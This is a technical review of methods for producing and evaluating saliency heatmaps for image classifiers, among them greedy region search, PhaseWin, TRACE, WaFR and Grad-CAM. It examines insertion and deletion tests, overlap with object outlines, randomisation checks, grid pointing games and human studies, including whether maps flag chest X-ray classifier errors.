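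If F is submodular, starts at 0 for the empty set and never falls when a region is added, a theorem from 1978 guarantees that the greedy set of k regions scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for k regions. The greedy set and the best set may still contain different regions. Without submodularity, the greedy set can score far worse. In the both-needed picture, no region raises the score on its own, so a greedy search might start with the lawn. Whatever it adds second, the pair would score 0, although the head and body together score 1.

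Chen and colleagues offer a proof that their objective is submodular. For three of the objective's four parts, the proof assumes each region is so small that adding it barely changes the network's output. But each of the 25 regions in their bird photograph covers 4% of the image, and if regions had so little effect, the search would have no influential regions to find.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, reach the opposite conclusion for a simpler score:

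F(S) = G(S) + G(V) − G(V∖S)

Here V is the set of all regions, and G(S) is the class score when only the regions in S are visible, so it measures how much those regions support the class on their own. The difference G(V) − G(V∖S) measures how much the score drops when those regions are hidden from the full image.

This score is submodular only if the regions don't interact. A region raises F by the same amount whether it joins first or last. In both cases the gain is what the region adds to an empty image plus what the full image loses without it. Submodularity requires diminishing returns, so a region's gain can't rise as the set grows. Since the first and last gains are equal, every gain in between must equal them too, which makes F a sum of fixed contributions from each region.

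Both test functions are such cases, since F equals z1 + z2 for each. A greedy search on F ranks both important regions ahead of the lawn in either picture, but it doesn't distinguish the two pictures. For a classifier that needs all three regions, the successive gains are 1, 0 and 1, which breaks the rule.

Gu and colleagues also tracked the gain in score at each step of the greedy search for two object detectors on one image. The gains grew for Florence-2 and mostly shrank for Grounding DINO. One image is little evidence of how common each pattern is, but the gains in a greedy search cannot grow if the score is submodular and never falls as regions are added.

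*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include the first author of *Less is More*, now uses a three-part version of the objective without assuming submodularity or claiming the guarantee. The case for greedy search therefore has to rest on how well it does in experiments.

### PhaseWin: testing fewer candidates

With 50 regions, a greedy search tests 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 candidate sets. The two-sided score needs two runs of the classifier for each, or 2,550 in total, and twice as many regions would need about four times as many runs. (XRAI also adds segments greedily, but it calculates its pixel scores once, so the ranking needs no further runs.)

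PhaseWin saves runs by not testing every region again at every step:

1. Test all the remaining regions and add the one with the largest gain.
2. Put regions whose gain is at least a set fraction of that value on a shortlist. Drop those with almost no gain, and leave the others for later.
3. Work through the shortlist with a window of 16 regions, testing only the leading candidates again and either adding or postponing each one.
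4. When the gains fall too far below the current reference value, start again with a full scan.

Gu and colleagues tested it on 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs per model, each divided into about 50 SLIC superpixels. Two of the models, the transformer ViT-L/14 and the convolutional network RN101, are versions of CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with written class names.

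| Model | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | RISE | 0.636 | 0.316 | 5,000 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | greedy | 0.824 | 0.139 | 1,736 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | PhaseWin | 0.799 | 0.163 | 872 |
| CLIP RN101 | RISE | 0.463 | 0.123 | 5,000 |
| CLIP RN101 | greedy | 0.653 | 0.065 | 1,737 |
| CLIP RN101 | PhaseWin | 0.598 | 0.067 | 951 |
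| ResNet-101 | RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |
| ResNet-101 | greedy | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |
| ResNet-101 | PhaseWin | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |

The greedy search needed fewer than 2,550 runs, probably because SLIC often returns fewer regions than the user requests, and about 41 regions would explain the lower number. PhaseWin used roughly half as many runs and kept 95% of the greedy search's insertion area on average. On misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target, it kept 87%.

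About 13% of the classification images were unstable cases, in which a region's early gain poorly predicted its later contribution. Without these images, the gap to the greedy search was under 2%, but a user can't know in advance which ones to leave out.

Gu and colleagues prove that the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of regions if the regions fall into a fixed number of groups and the first region from each group brings most of the gain. This condition describes overlapping evidence better than evidence that works only in combination. Their detection results are consistent with this. With 50 regions on the COCO photographs, PhaseWin cut the number of runs by 79% for Grounding DINO but by only 14% for Florence-2, whose gains had grown in the example image.

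When the number of regions doubled from 50 to 100 with Grounding DINO, PhaseWin's runs rose more than fivefold, from 537 to 2,853. The larger test also used a wider window and a different stopping threshold, so the result doesn't refute the theorem. Still, a user who wants finer regions can't assume that the number of runs will grow only in proportion to the number of regions.

### Starting from a better set

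A greedy search never undoes a choice. Suppose region 1 scores 0.5 alone, while regions 2 and 3 each score 0.4 alone but 1 together. Region 1 scores 0.6 when paired with either of them. The search picks region 1 first, so the best pair it can reach scores 0.6, and it misses the pair of regions 2 and 3.

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, look for a good set before the greedy search begins. One of their methods, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into coarse blocks and tests the blocks singly and in pairs. The other, TRACE, looks for the best set of exactly k regions:

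1. Draw random sets of k regions and record the class score with only those regions visible.
2. Keep the highest-scoring sets.
3. Make the regions that appear often in them more likely in the next draw, and repeat.

TRACE then ranks the regions of the best set greedily and keeps only as many as are needed to reach 80% of that set's score. An ordinary search continues from there.

On correctly classified photographs with 64 regions, starting with TRACE raised the greedy search's insertion area for CLIP ViT-L/14 from 0.843 to 0.868, with fewer runs overall. On the other two models insertion improved and deletion got worse:

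| Model | Search | Insertion | Deletion | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP RN101 | greedy | 0.668 | 0.046 | 4,080 |
| CLIP RN101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.685 | 0.072 | 3,580 |
| ResNet-101 | greedy | 0.841 | 0.130 | 4,080 |
| ResNet-101 | TRACE, then greedy | 0.848 | 0.142 | 3,730 |

TRACE's default setting scores a set of regions only by how well it supports the prediction on its own, not by how much of the prediction remains when the set is removed. This would explain the trade-off. CoPAIR did better than TRACE on CLIP RN101, with an insertion area of 0.704, so neither starting method is best for every model.

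### Gigapixel images

Even PhaseWin scans all the regions several times, which is impractical for a tissue slide with billions of pixels. WaFR, the search by Danese and colleagues, avoids scanning most of the slide at fine resolution by subdividing only squares whose removal changes the score. On slides of 1.0 to 5.5 billion pixels, it needed a median of 176 classifier runs to search down to patches 224 pixels wide. The number ranged from 166 to 902 because the search subdivides more squares when the evidence is scattered.

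Danese and colleagues measured how often a tumour patch ranked above a nearby healthy one. Across the tumour slides, WaFR scored 0.949, h-Shap, which calculates Shapley values on a similar hierarchy, scored 0.922, and LIMA, a later version of the greedy method by Chen and colleagues, scored 0.725. On one slide, WaFR took 6.3 seconds, h-Shap took 255 and LIMA took 982. Grad-CAM located the tumours better than WaFR, but it needs access to the network's layers.

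### A network that predicts the ranking

Schinagl and colleagues move the heavy computation into training. Their method, AHA (Amortized Hybrid Attribution), trains a second network to produce heatmaps for one specific classifier. The trained network then produces each heatmap in a single pass, and a few optional gradient steps can refine the result.

The training objective is the deletion and insertion areas themselves. Computing them means sorting the scores, which has no useful gradient, because a small change in a score usually leaves the order unchanged and occasionally makes it jump. AHA therefore replaces the sorted order with a soft one. It compares each region's score a_i with evenly spaced target values p_j, one for each place in the ranking:

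L_ij = −(a_i − p_j)²

The method adds random noise to the table, divides by a temperature, and converts the entries to positive numbers. It then rescales the rows and columns in turn until each adds up to 1, so that each entry gives the degree to which region i occupies place j. Adding up each region's entries for the first k places gives a soft mask that partly fades regions near the cut-off and lets gradients pass through.

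The training ranks grid cells instead of single pixels and keeps changing the grid size, partly to stop the network from learning pixel-level patterns that lower the class score without marking real evidence. Training directly on a test creates this risk.

### Optimising the quantity that the test measures

Search methods win insertion and deletion tests largely because they optimise the same quantity. For the two-sided score the match is exact. If S_k contains the first k of n regions and both tests use the same fill, then

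(1/n) Σ_k F(S_k) = insertion area − deletion area + G(V)

The last term is the same for every order, so the greedy search works step by step towards the largest gap between the two areas. This gap is the symmetric relevance gain of Blücher and colleagues. RISE and Grad-CAM were not designed to maximise it, so scoring higher than they do on this measure is weak evidence of a better explanation in any wider sense.

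Defenders of these methods can reply that it is fair to judge a map by the quantity it was optimised for if that quantity is all the map is meant to show. If a map is meant only to show that its first ten regions restore most of the class score on a grey background, showing those regions to the classifier is the right check. In this narrow sense, a larger insertion area is a better result, just as a shorter route is a better result from a planner that minimises distance.

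Most people read a heatmap as an account of what the classifier used in the intact photograph, and the reply doesn't cover that reading. A search that tries over a thousand masked images and keeps the best ones may also find masks to which the classifier responds oddly. Chen and colleagues searched 400 misclassified bird photographs for regions that would raise the probability of the correct species. The highest probability they found averaged 0.45 with a grid of 25 patches and 0.55 with 144. Smaller patches may isolate the bird better, but they also give the search more chances to find masks in which the black fill itself raises the probability, and the probability alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

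The advantage doesn't always seem to carry over to other settings. When Danese and colleagues ran LIMA on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, its insertion area was 0.675, below 0.736 for RISE and 0.718 for LIME, and its deletion area of 0.141 was slightly worse than theirs. The objective, regions and network all differed from those in the PhaseWin experiments, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

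A more independent test would keep the order fixed and change what the search could exploit. Researchers could search with a grey fill, then test with an inpainter or a different division into regions. If the order still did well, the fill would be less likely to explain its success. They could also plant a cue the classifier is known to rely on and check whether the search ranks it first.

Jiao and colleagues check the search results in a different way, by using them for training. They run a greedy search on a photograph, then train the classifier so that the same search on a flipped or rotated copy would choose the corresponding regions. On ImageNet, average accuracy on transformed photographs rose by 0.55 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 0.33 for ConvNeXt-B, while accuracy on the originals fell by at most 0.30 points. The search doesn't optimise accuracy, so these gains are some evidence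 that the chosen regions matter to the classifier, but they are small and don't show that any particular heatmap is right. In a separate experiment on a vision transformer, the training improved the insertion area by 52%. This result is less informative because the training pushed the classifier towards the behaviour that the insertion test rewards.

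## Comparing methods with object outlines, known answers and human judgement

Besides running deletion and insertion tests, researchers compare heatmaps with outlines of the object, check them in cases where they already know which parts of the image can matter, and test what people can do when they see them.

### Overlap with the object

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU:

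IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B)

Here A is the area that the map marks, usually everything above some threshold, and B is the area of the object. Suppose a dog covers 100 squares of a picture and the map marks 80 squares, 60 of them on the dog. The two areas share 60 squares and together cover 120, so the IoU is 0.5.

The pointing game takes the highest point of the map and counts a hit if that point lies on an object of the right class. The score is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and misses. Only the highest point counts, so the rest of the map has no effect on the score.

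The ImageNet localisation task counts an answer as correct only if the network names the right class and the box drawn from the map has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box. Selvaraju and colleagues report these errors for the network's top prediction. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of correctly classified photographs whose box was wrong.

| Method | Wrong class | Wrong class or box | Wrong box, given the right class |
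|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 30.38% | 56.51% | 37.5% |
| class activation mapping, modified VGG-16 | 33.40% | 57.20% | 35.7% |
| input gradients, VGG-16 | 30.38% | 61.12% | 44.2% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 30.38% | 70.92% | 58.2% |

c-MWP is an earlier method that traces a class back through the network with a probabilistic rule. Grad-CAM has the lowest total error, but it slightly beats class activation mapping only because the network retrained for class activation mapping misclassifies more images. When the predicted class is right, class activation mapping produces slightly better boxes.

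Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules of the pointing game. They made a map for each of the network's top five predictions and rejected a prediction if its map's highest value fell below a threshold. Rejecting a class that was not in the photograph counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58% and c-MWP 60.30%. These scores depend both on whether the peak falls on the object and on whether the map stays weak when the predicted class is absent, so they are not comparable with results under the original rules.

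Kapishnikov and colleagues compared XRAI with object outlines on an ImageNet segmentation dataset:

| Method | AUC (higher is better) | F1 (higher is better) | Mean absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| integrated gradients, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| integrated gradients, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |

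AUC is the pixel-ranking measure used in the Guided IG tests. F1 combines the share of marked pixels that lie on the object with the share of the object that the map marks. The mean absolute error is the average difference between the map and an ideal map that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere.

XRAI clearly scores best on all three measures. It uses the same pixel scores as integrated gradients with black and white baselines, so the rise in AUC from 0.729 to 0.836 comes from grouping the pixels into segments. These segments follow colour edges, as object outlines tend to, so much of XRAI's lead may come from the edges in the image rather than from how the network classifies it.

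Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that their test with blurred pictures can replace localisation tests when a dataset has no object outlines. The methods rank similarly on both tests, but the gaps between them differ. XRAI and Grad-CAM almost tie on the blurred pictures, while XRAI's AUC is 0.094 higher than Grad-CAM's on the outlines.

### Why a truthful map can score badly

Draelos and Carin argue that nobody should use IoU to judge whether an explanation is correct. If a network recognises trains by the tracks, an accurate map marks the tracks and gets a low IoU, while a method that wrongly marked the train would score higher. The test assumes that the network uses the object, but people make heatmaps largely because they don't know whether it does. Draelos and Carin extend the objection to studies that ask people how well a map fits the object, since those people are in effect estimating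 the IoU by eye.

A truthful map can also score badly when the network uses only the object. If a classifier recognises the dog in the earlier example by its head alone, and the head covers 20 squares, a map that marks exactly those squares has an IoU of 0.2.

In the networks Draelos and Carin tested, HiResCAM represents the model's calculation exactly and Grad-CAM does not, yet Grad-CAM matched object outlines better on the ResNet-34 variant. Its average IoU on PASCAL VOC 2012 was 31.8%, against 29.1% for HiResCAM, using the best threshold for each method, class and network. The gap was widest for sofas, at 36.3% against 28.3%.

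On the DenseNet-121 variant, the averages were almost equal, at 29.4% and 28.9%, and HiResCAM did better in 9 of the 20 classes. Grad-CAM's errors therefore don't always improve the overlap. But the ResNet-34 result still shows that a map with a higher IoU isn't necessarily more faithful.

The 42 workers who compared the two methods' maps also favoured Grad-CAM, which had the higher IoU. In 18 of the 20 classes, they more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be the one focused on the object. For sofas, they chose Grad-CAM 80% of the time and HiResCAM 13%.

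Draelos and Carin also use IoU to judge the network. They argue that if a map is known to be exact, a low IoU means that the network relies on background or on other objects, and they conclude this about their own two networks. A low IoU is not enough to support that conclusion, because a network that uses only a dog's head also produces one. Karjauv's experiment with hidden objects also showed that a cell over the background may hold information from the object.

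### When outlines are the right standard

The objection doesn't apply when the map is meant to find the object. Drawing outlines by hand is slow, so researchers train networks to outline objects using photographs labelled only by class, and they often start from a Grad-CAM map. For this purpose, a map that spreads from the dog's head to the rest of the dog is better than one that covers only the head. Draelos and Carin accept IoU as a reasonable measure for this task and suggest that Grad-CAM may be more useful for it.

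Medical software that points doctors to abnormalities should also pass a pointing test, whatever network it uses. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer to detect findings such as fluid or an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. Among 520 findings that radiologists had outlined, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% with DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Other radiologists had marked the most representative point of each finding, and their points fell inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

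The hit rate depended heavily on the finding. DenseNet-121 reached 96.4% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied its training images, but only 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is a large target near the middle of the image, so even a coarse map can hit it.

### Randomising the network

Even when researchers don't know the right map for a trained network, they can check whether a map depends on what the network learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed the best-known check of this kind, which replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and makes the map again. One variant randomises more and more layers in turn, and another randomises a single layer and keeps the rest. If the map hardly changes, it depends little on what the network learned, so it can't help anyone debug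 the network.

For example, the gradient of the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights from (3, 1) to (−1, 2) changes the gradient map in the same way.

A companion check trains the same network design on images whose labels have been shuffled. The network has to memorise labels that have nothing to do with the pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. According to the technical review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar two maps were using rank correlation, a standard index of structural similarity and a comparison of edge directions.

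Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which is partly based on it. Draelos and Carin cite research showing that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input picture, which would explain why its maps look convincing even when the weights are random.

Integrated gradients did not clearly pass the visual part of the check, and Kapishnikov and colleagues dispute what that means. They cite an analysis by Sundararajan and Taly in which attributions for random and trained networks were uncorrelated. They also show maps for a network trained on handwritten digits with random labels. With black and white baselines, its attributions were scattered, while those of a correctly trained network lay on the digit.

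The choice of baseline probably matters here. For a white digit on black, a black baseline gives every pixel outside the digit an attribution of zero, so the map has the shape of the digit even if the gradients are pure noise. Two maps can therefore look alike even when their gradients are completely different.

Kapishnikov and colleagues conclude that XRAI passes too, because it depends on integrated gradients. That reasoning holds for how XRAI ranks the segments, but the segments themselves come from the image and don't change with the network's weights. XRAI maps of a random and a trained network could therefore still share many boundaries.

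Passing the check is weak evidence that a method explains the network. Random numbers generated from the network's weights would pass, because they would change whenever the weights did. Grad-CAM passes, yet it also marked the strip of the picture that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' network could not use. LIME gives the test functions z1·z2 and z1 + z2 − z1·z2 the same coefficients, (½, ½, 0), so a map can also stay the same when a classifier's behaviour changes in a way that matters. Failing is more informative, provided the maps' similarity doesn't simply come from the input.

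### Grids with disconnected pictures

Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, built a stricter test from an existing one called the grid pointing game. The original game joins four photographs of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid and explains the score for one of the classes. The result is the share of all positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

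L = positive attribution in the right photograph / positive attribution in the whole grid

An even map scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1. The game uses only photographs that the network classifies with a probability of at least 0.99, so that each is good evidence for its own class.

The game can still penalise an accurate map. The network processes the whole grid, so if two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, fur in one may raise the score for the breed in the other. Attribution outside the right photograph is therefore not necessarily wrong.

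Rao and colleagues remove this doubt by passing each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and giving each its own final classifier. The score for the top left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is an error. They place a second photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner to catch methods that mark the class wherever it appears.

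Cutting connections is cleaner than painting over the other photographs, because a painted patch can still affect the output through its shape and position, as Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) point out in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

In a small example of the error this test detects, each of the four photographs is one cell of a single feature map. The activation is 1 for the two photographs that show the class and 0 for the others. The score equals the top left activation, so the gradient is 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM averages the gradients to ¼ and multiplies the whole feature map by this weight, so both photographs that show the class get a value of ¼, even though the score depends only on the top left cell.

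| Method | Top left | Bottom right | Each of the other two | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| occlusion | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | ¼ | ¼ | 0 | 0.5 |
| RISE | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0.4 |

The RISE values hold if each photograph is visible in half of the masks. The top left photograph then scores 1, and the other three score ½, the average over all masks.

Rao and colleagues found the same pattern in real networks, with 2,000 attributions per method:

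- Plain gradients, integrated gradients and gradient times input were almost perfect, because the gradient is exactly zero in a disconnected photograph.
- Occlusion did well too, since hiding a disconnected photograph leaves the score unchanged. Its few errors came from windows that straddled a border.
- Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM marked both photographs of the class at the last layer. LayerCAM, which has no single weight per channel, didn't.
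- RISE did badly.

The experiments first used VGG11 and ResNet-18, and the pattern held in deeper networks such as VGG19 and ResNet-152. The experiments did not test LIME or XRAI.

Rao and colleagues attribute RISE's result to its random masks, because an irrelevant pixel gets the same credit as a relevant one that shares its mask. They used 1,000 masks. Using more would reduce the noise but leave L in the example at 0.4. Subtracting the average score would raise L to 1.

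A method can pass this test and still be of little use. Plain gradients are almost perfect on disconnected photographs, but in the ordinary grid game they put nearly as much attribution outside the right photograph as inside it. The test also can't check where in the right photograph the attribution should go, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. Occlusion passes the test even though it gives a blank map for the either-enough function. The test doesn't expose this failure because the second photograph of the class is disconnected, so it can't substitute for the first.

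Rao and colleagues also found that some differences between methods come from the layer at which each method is applied. Grad-CAM usually explains only the part of the network after the last convolutional layer, while integrated gradients explains the whole network. When they applied integrated gradients at that layer too, it located the right photograph about as well as Grad-CAM did.

Blurring the pixel scores had a similar effect. On VGG11, integrated gradients computed at the input and smoothed with a wide filter did better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The rank correlation between the two methods' results on individual grids rose from 0.34 to 0.80. Some of the advantage of region-level methods in localisation may therefore come from averaging over neighbouring pixels.

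### A planted marker

Another way to create a known answer is to train the network to use a shortcut. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a classifier trained on images with an added marker. Its accuracy was 98.0% on marked test images and 63.0% on clean ones, so it relied on the marker. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the marker in all the marked images, and the highest point of a plain gradient map in 96% of them.

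On 92% of clean images, Grad-CAM's peak still fell where the marker would have been, compared with 56% for the gradient map. The book counts this in Grad-CAM's favour because it reveals the shortcut even when the marker is missing. That makes sense for someone inspecting the network as a whole, but it could mislead someone who wants to know what supported the prediction for one clean image, since the marker isn't there. The network may respond to the marker's absence. Changing those pixels and running the network again would test this.

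### Naming the class and picking the better network

Selvaraju and colleagues ran two studies with paid online workers. Both used Guided Grad-CAM rather than the plain Grad-CAM heatmap.

In the first, 43 workers looked at explanations of photographs that contained exactly two kinds of object and said which of the two each explanation showed. Nine workers rated each of 90 combinations of image and class. Workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Adding Grad-CAM to deconvolution, another method that produces pixel-level detail, raised their accuracy from 53.33% to 61.23%.

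With two possible answers, a worker who guesses will be right 50% of the time. Guided backpropagation hardly distinguishes between classes, so a worker who names the same object each time will also be right about half the time. Grad-CAM clearly adds information about the class, but 61% is only 11 points better than guessing.

In the second study, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and AlexNet for images where both networks had made the same correct prediction. They rated which network seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). VGG-16 is the more accurate network. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

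Workers showed most of this preference even without Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation also fails the randomisation check, so they may have been responding to something other than what the networks had learned, such as sharper pictures from VGG-16's design. The study compared only two networks, so it can't rule this out. Testing whether people were judging reliability or appearance would require a poor network with attractive maps.

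### Recognising a scene from 5% of the picture

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues tested whether people and a network can recognise a scene from the areas that an explanation ranks highest. They made four versions of each of 60 photographs, covering six kinds of scene, and blacked out everything except the top 5% of the image. In two versions, the visible area came from Grad-CAM or XRAI, applied to a ResNet-152. In the other two, it came from the eye movements of people classifying the photographs, or from shapes that people drew around the part they thought most relevant.

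In the first experiment, 24 people read a label such as "desert", saw one of these fragments and said whether the two matched. Wrong labels were often easy to reject, for example when the label was "desert" and the fragment showed a dark square indoors. The second experiment, with 24 new people, therefore paired each scene with its closest rival, such as an office with a dining room. The network also classified the fragments, choosing from 365 kinds of scene.

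| Scenes | Eye movements | Drawings | Grad-CAM | XRAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People's errors, second experiment** | | | | |
| lighthouses and windmills | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| offices and dining rooms | 6.2% | 9.0% | 6.0% | 16.2% |
| deserts and wheat fields | 12.9% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 19.4% |
| **Correct class among the network's top five** | | | | |
| lighthouses and windmills | 35% | 80% | 30% | 50% |
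| offices and dining rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| deserts and wheat fields | 5% | 15% | 15% | 0% |

People did better with XRAI than with Grad-CAM on lighthouses and windmills, but much worse on offices and dining rooms. In the third experiment, 32 of the participants rated how well each fragment showed its class, from 1 to 10, and the ratings followed the same pattern. XRAI got 8.6 and Grad-CAM 6.7 for lighthouses and windmills, while XRAI got 4.5 and Grad-CAM 7.2 for the rooms.

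The fragments suggest why. Grad-CAM often showed the bottom of a lighthouse and its surroundings but missed the top. In images of rooms, XRAI tended to pick single areas with clear edges, such as the seat of a chair or a dark computer screen. These are hard to identify out of context, whereas Grad-CAM often showed the dishes on a dining table.

The 5% limit probably exaggerates XRAI's difficulty with rooms. When Müller and colleagues showed the network more of each picture, XRAI's areas became the most useful for rooms once about 25% was visible. They did not repeat the human experiments with larger areas.

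The network recognised lighthouses and windmills best from people's drawings. With 20 photographs in each group, it got 16 right from the drawings, 10 from XRAI, 7 from eye movements and 6 from Grad-CAM. The eye movements covered much the same content as the drawings, but Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the scattered blobs that eye movements leave visible. If so, the result depends partly on the shape of the black mask, as in the missingness bias experiments.

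These experiments measure how recognisable an area is to people, which differs from whether the map is faithful to the network. If a network identifies offices by a dark rectangle, a correct map will highlight that rectangle, even though the fragment will confuse people.

### Catching a classifier's mistakes

Müller and colleagues had no group that worked without explanations, so their results can't show whether maps help. In two earlier studies they cite, by Chu and colleagues (2020) and Nguyen and colleagues (2021), people classified fully visible pictures no better with heatmaps than without, whether the maps marked relevant or irrelevant areas. In a study by Colin and colleagues (2022), maps helped people detect a network's biases and work out its strategy, but not understand its failures. Maps seem to help with the kind of task given to the students who noticed the snow in the husky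 and wolf study.

What a human study measures depends on what participants are asked to do. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 participants heatmaps of photographs with at least two objects and asked which object each map explained. Participants learned the answer only after choosing, and then rated how well the map worked. This order can expose a map that people like but misread. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether pixel-level maps gave enough information and made them trust the classification. A tidy map could score well on both questions even if the prediction was wrong.

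Chapagai and colleagues asked whether a plausible map makes a prediction more likely to be correct, which is what a doctor who checks the map has to assume. They measured plausibility with a number they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest) / (share of the image that the chest covers)

An even map has an E of 1. They tested how well E separated correct detections from false alarms, both at the hospital that supplied the training images and at other hospitals. They compared E with the network's margin, which is how far its score lay above the threshold for reporting a finding. The table shows the results for DenseNet-121 with Grad-CAM. A value of 0.5 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

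| Test images | Enrichment | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| training hospital (NIH, USA) | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford, USA | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi, Vietnam | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was useless at the two American hospitals and somewhat informative in Hanoi, though the margin was more informative there. Chapagai and colleagues then used data from the training hospital to fit a formula that predicted errors from the margin and from how much the network's output changed when they mirrored the X-ray. Adding enrichment to this formula made it worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, the network had been wrong slightly more often when its maps were more concentrated, and in Hanoi the reverse was true. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction as Grad-CAM's between these two sites.

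The researchers explain that a confident false alarm, like a real finding, rests on strong evidence that usually lies in the chest. A map in the right place is therefore weak evidence that the prediction is right. When they refitted the formula with local labels, enrichment still didn't help detect false alarms, though it gave small gains for findings that the network had missed.

No radiologists took part in this test of errors, and a radiologist looks at more than the share of the map inside the chest. The closest evidence on doctors that Chapagai and colleagues cite is a randomised study, which found that showing clinicians explanations did not offset the harm a systematically biased model did to their decisions.
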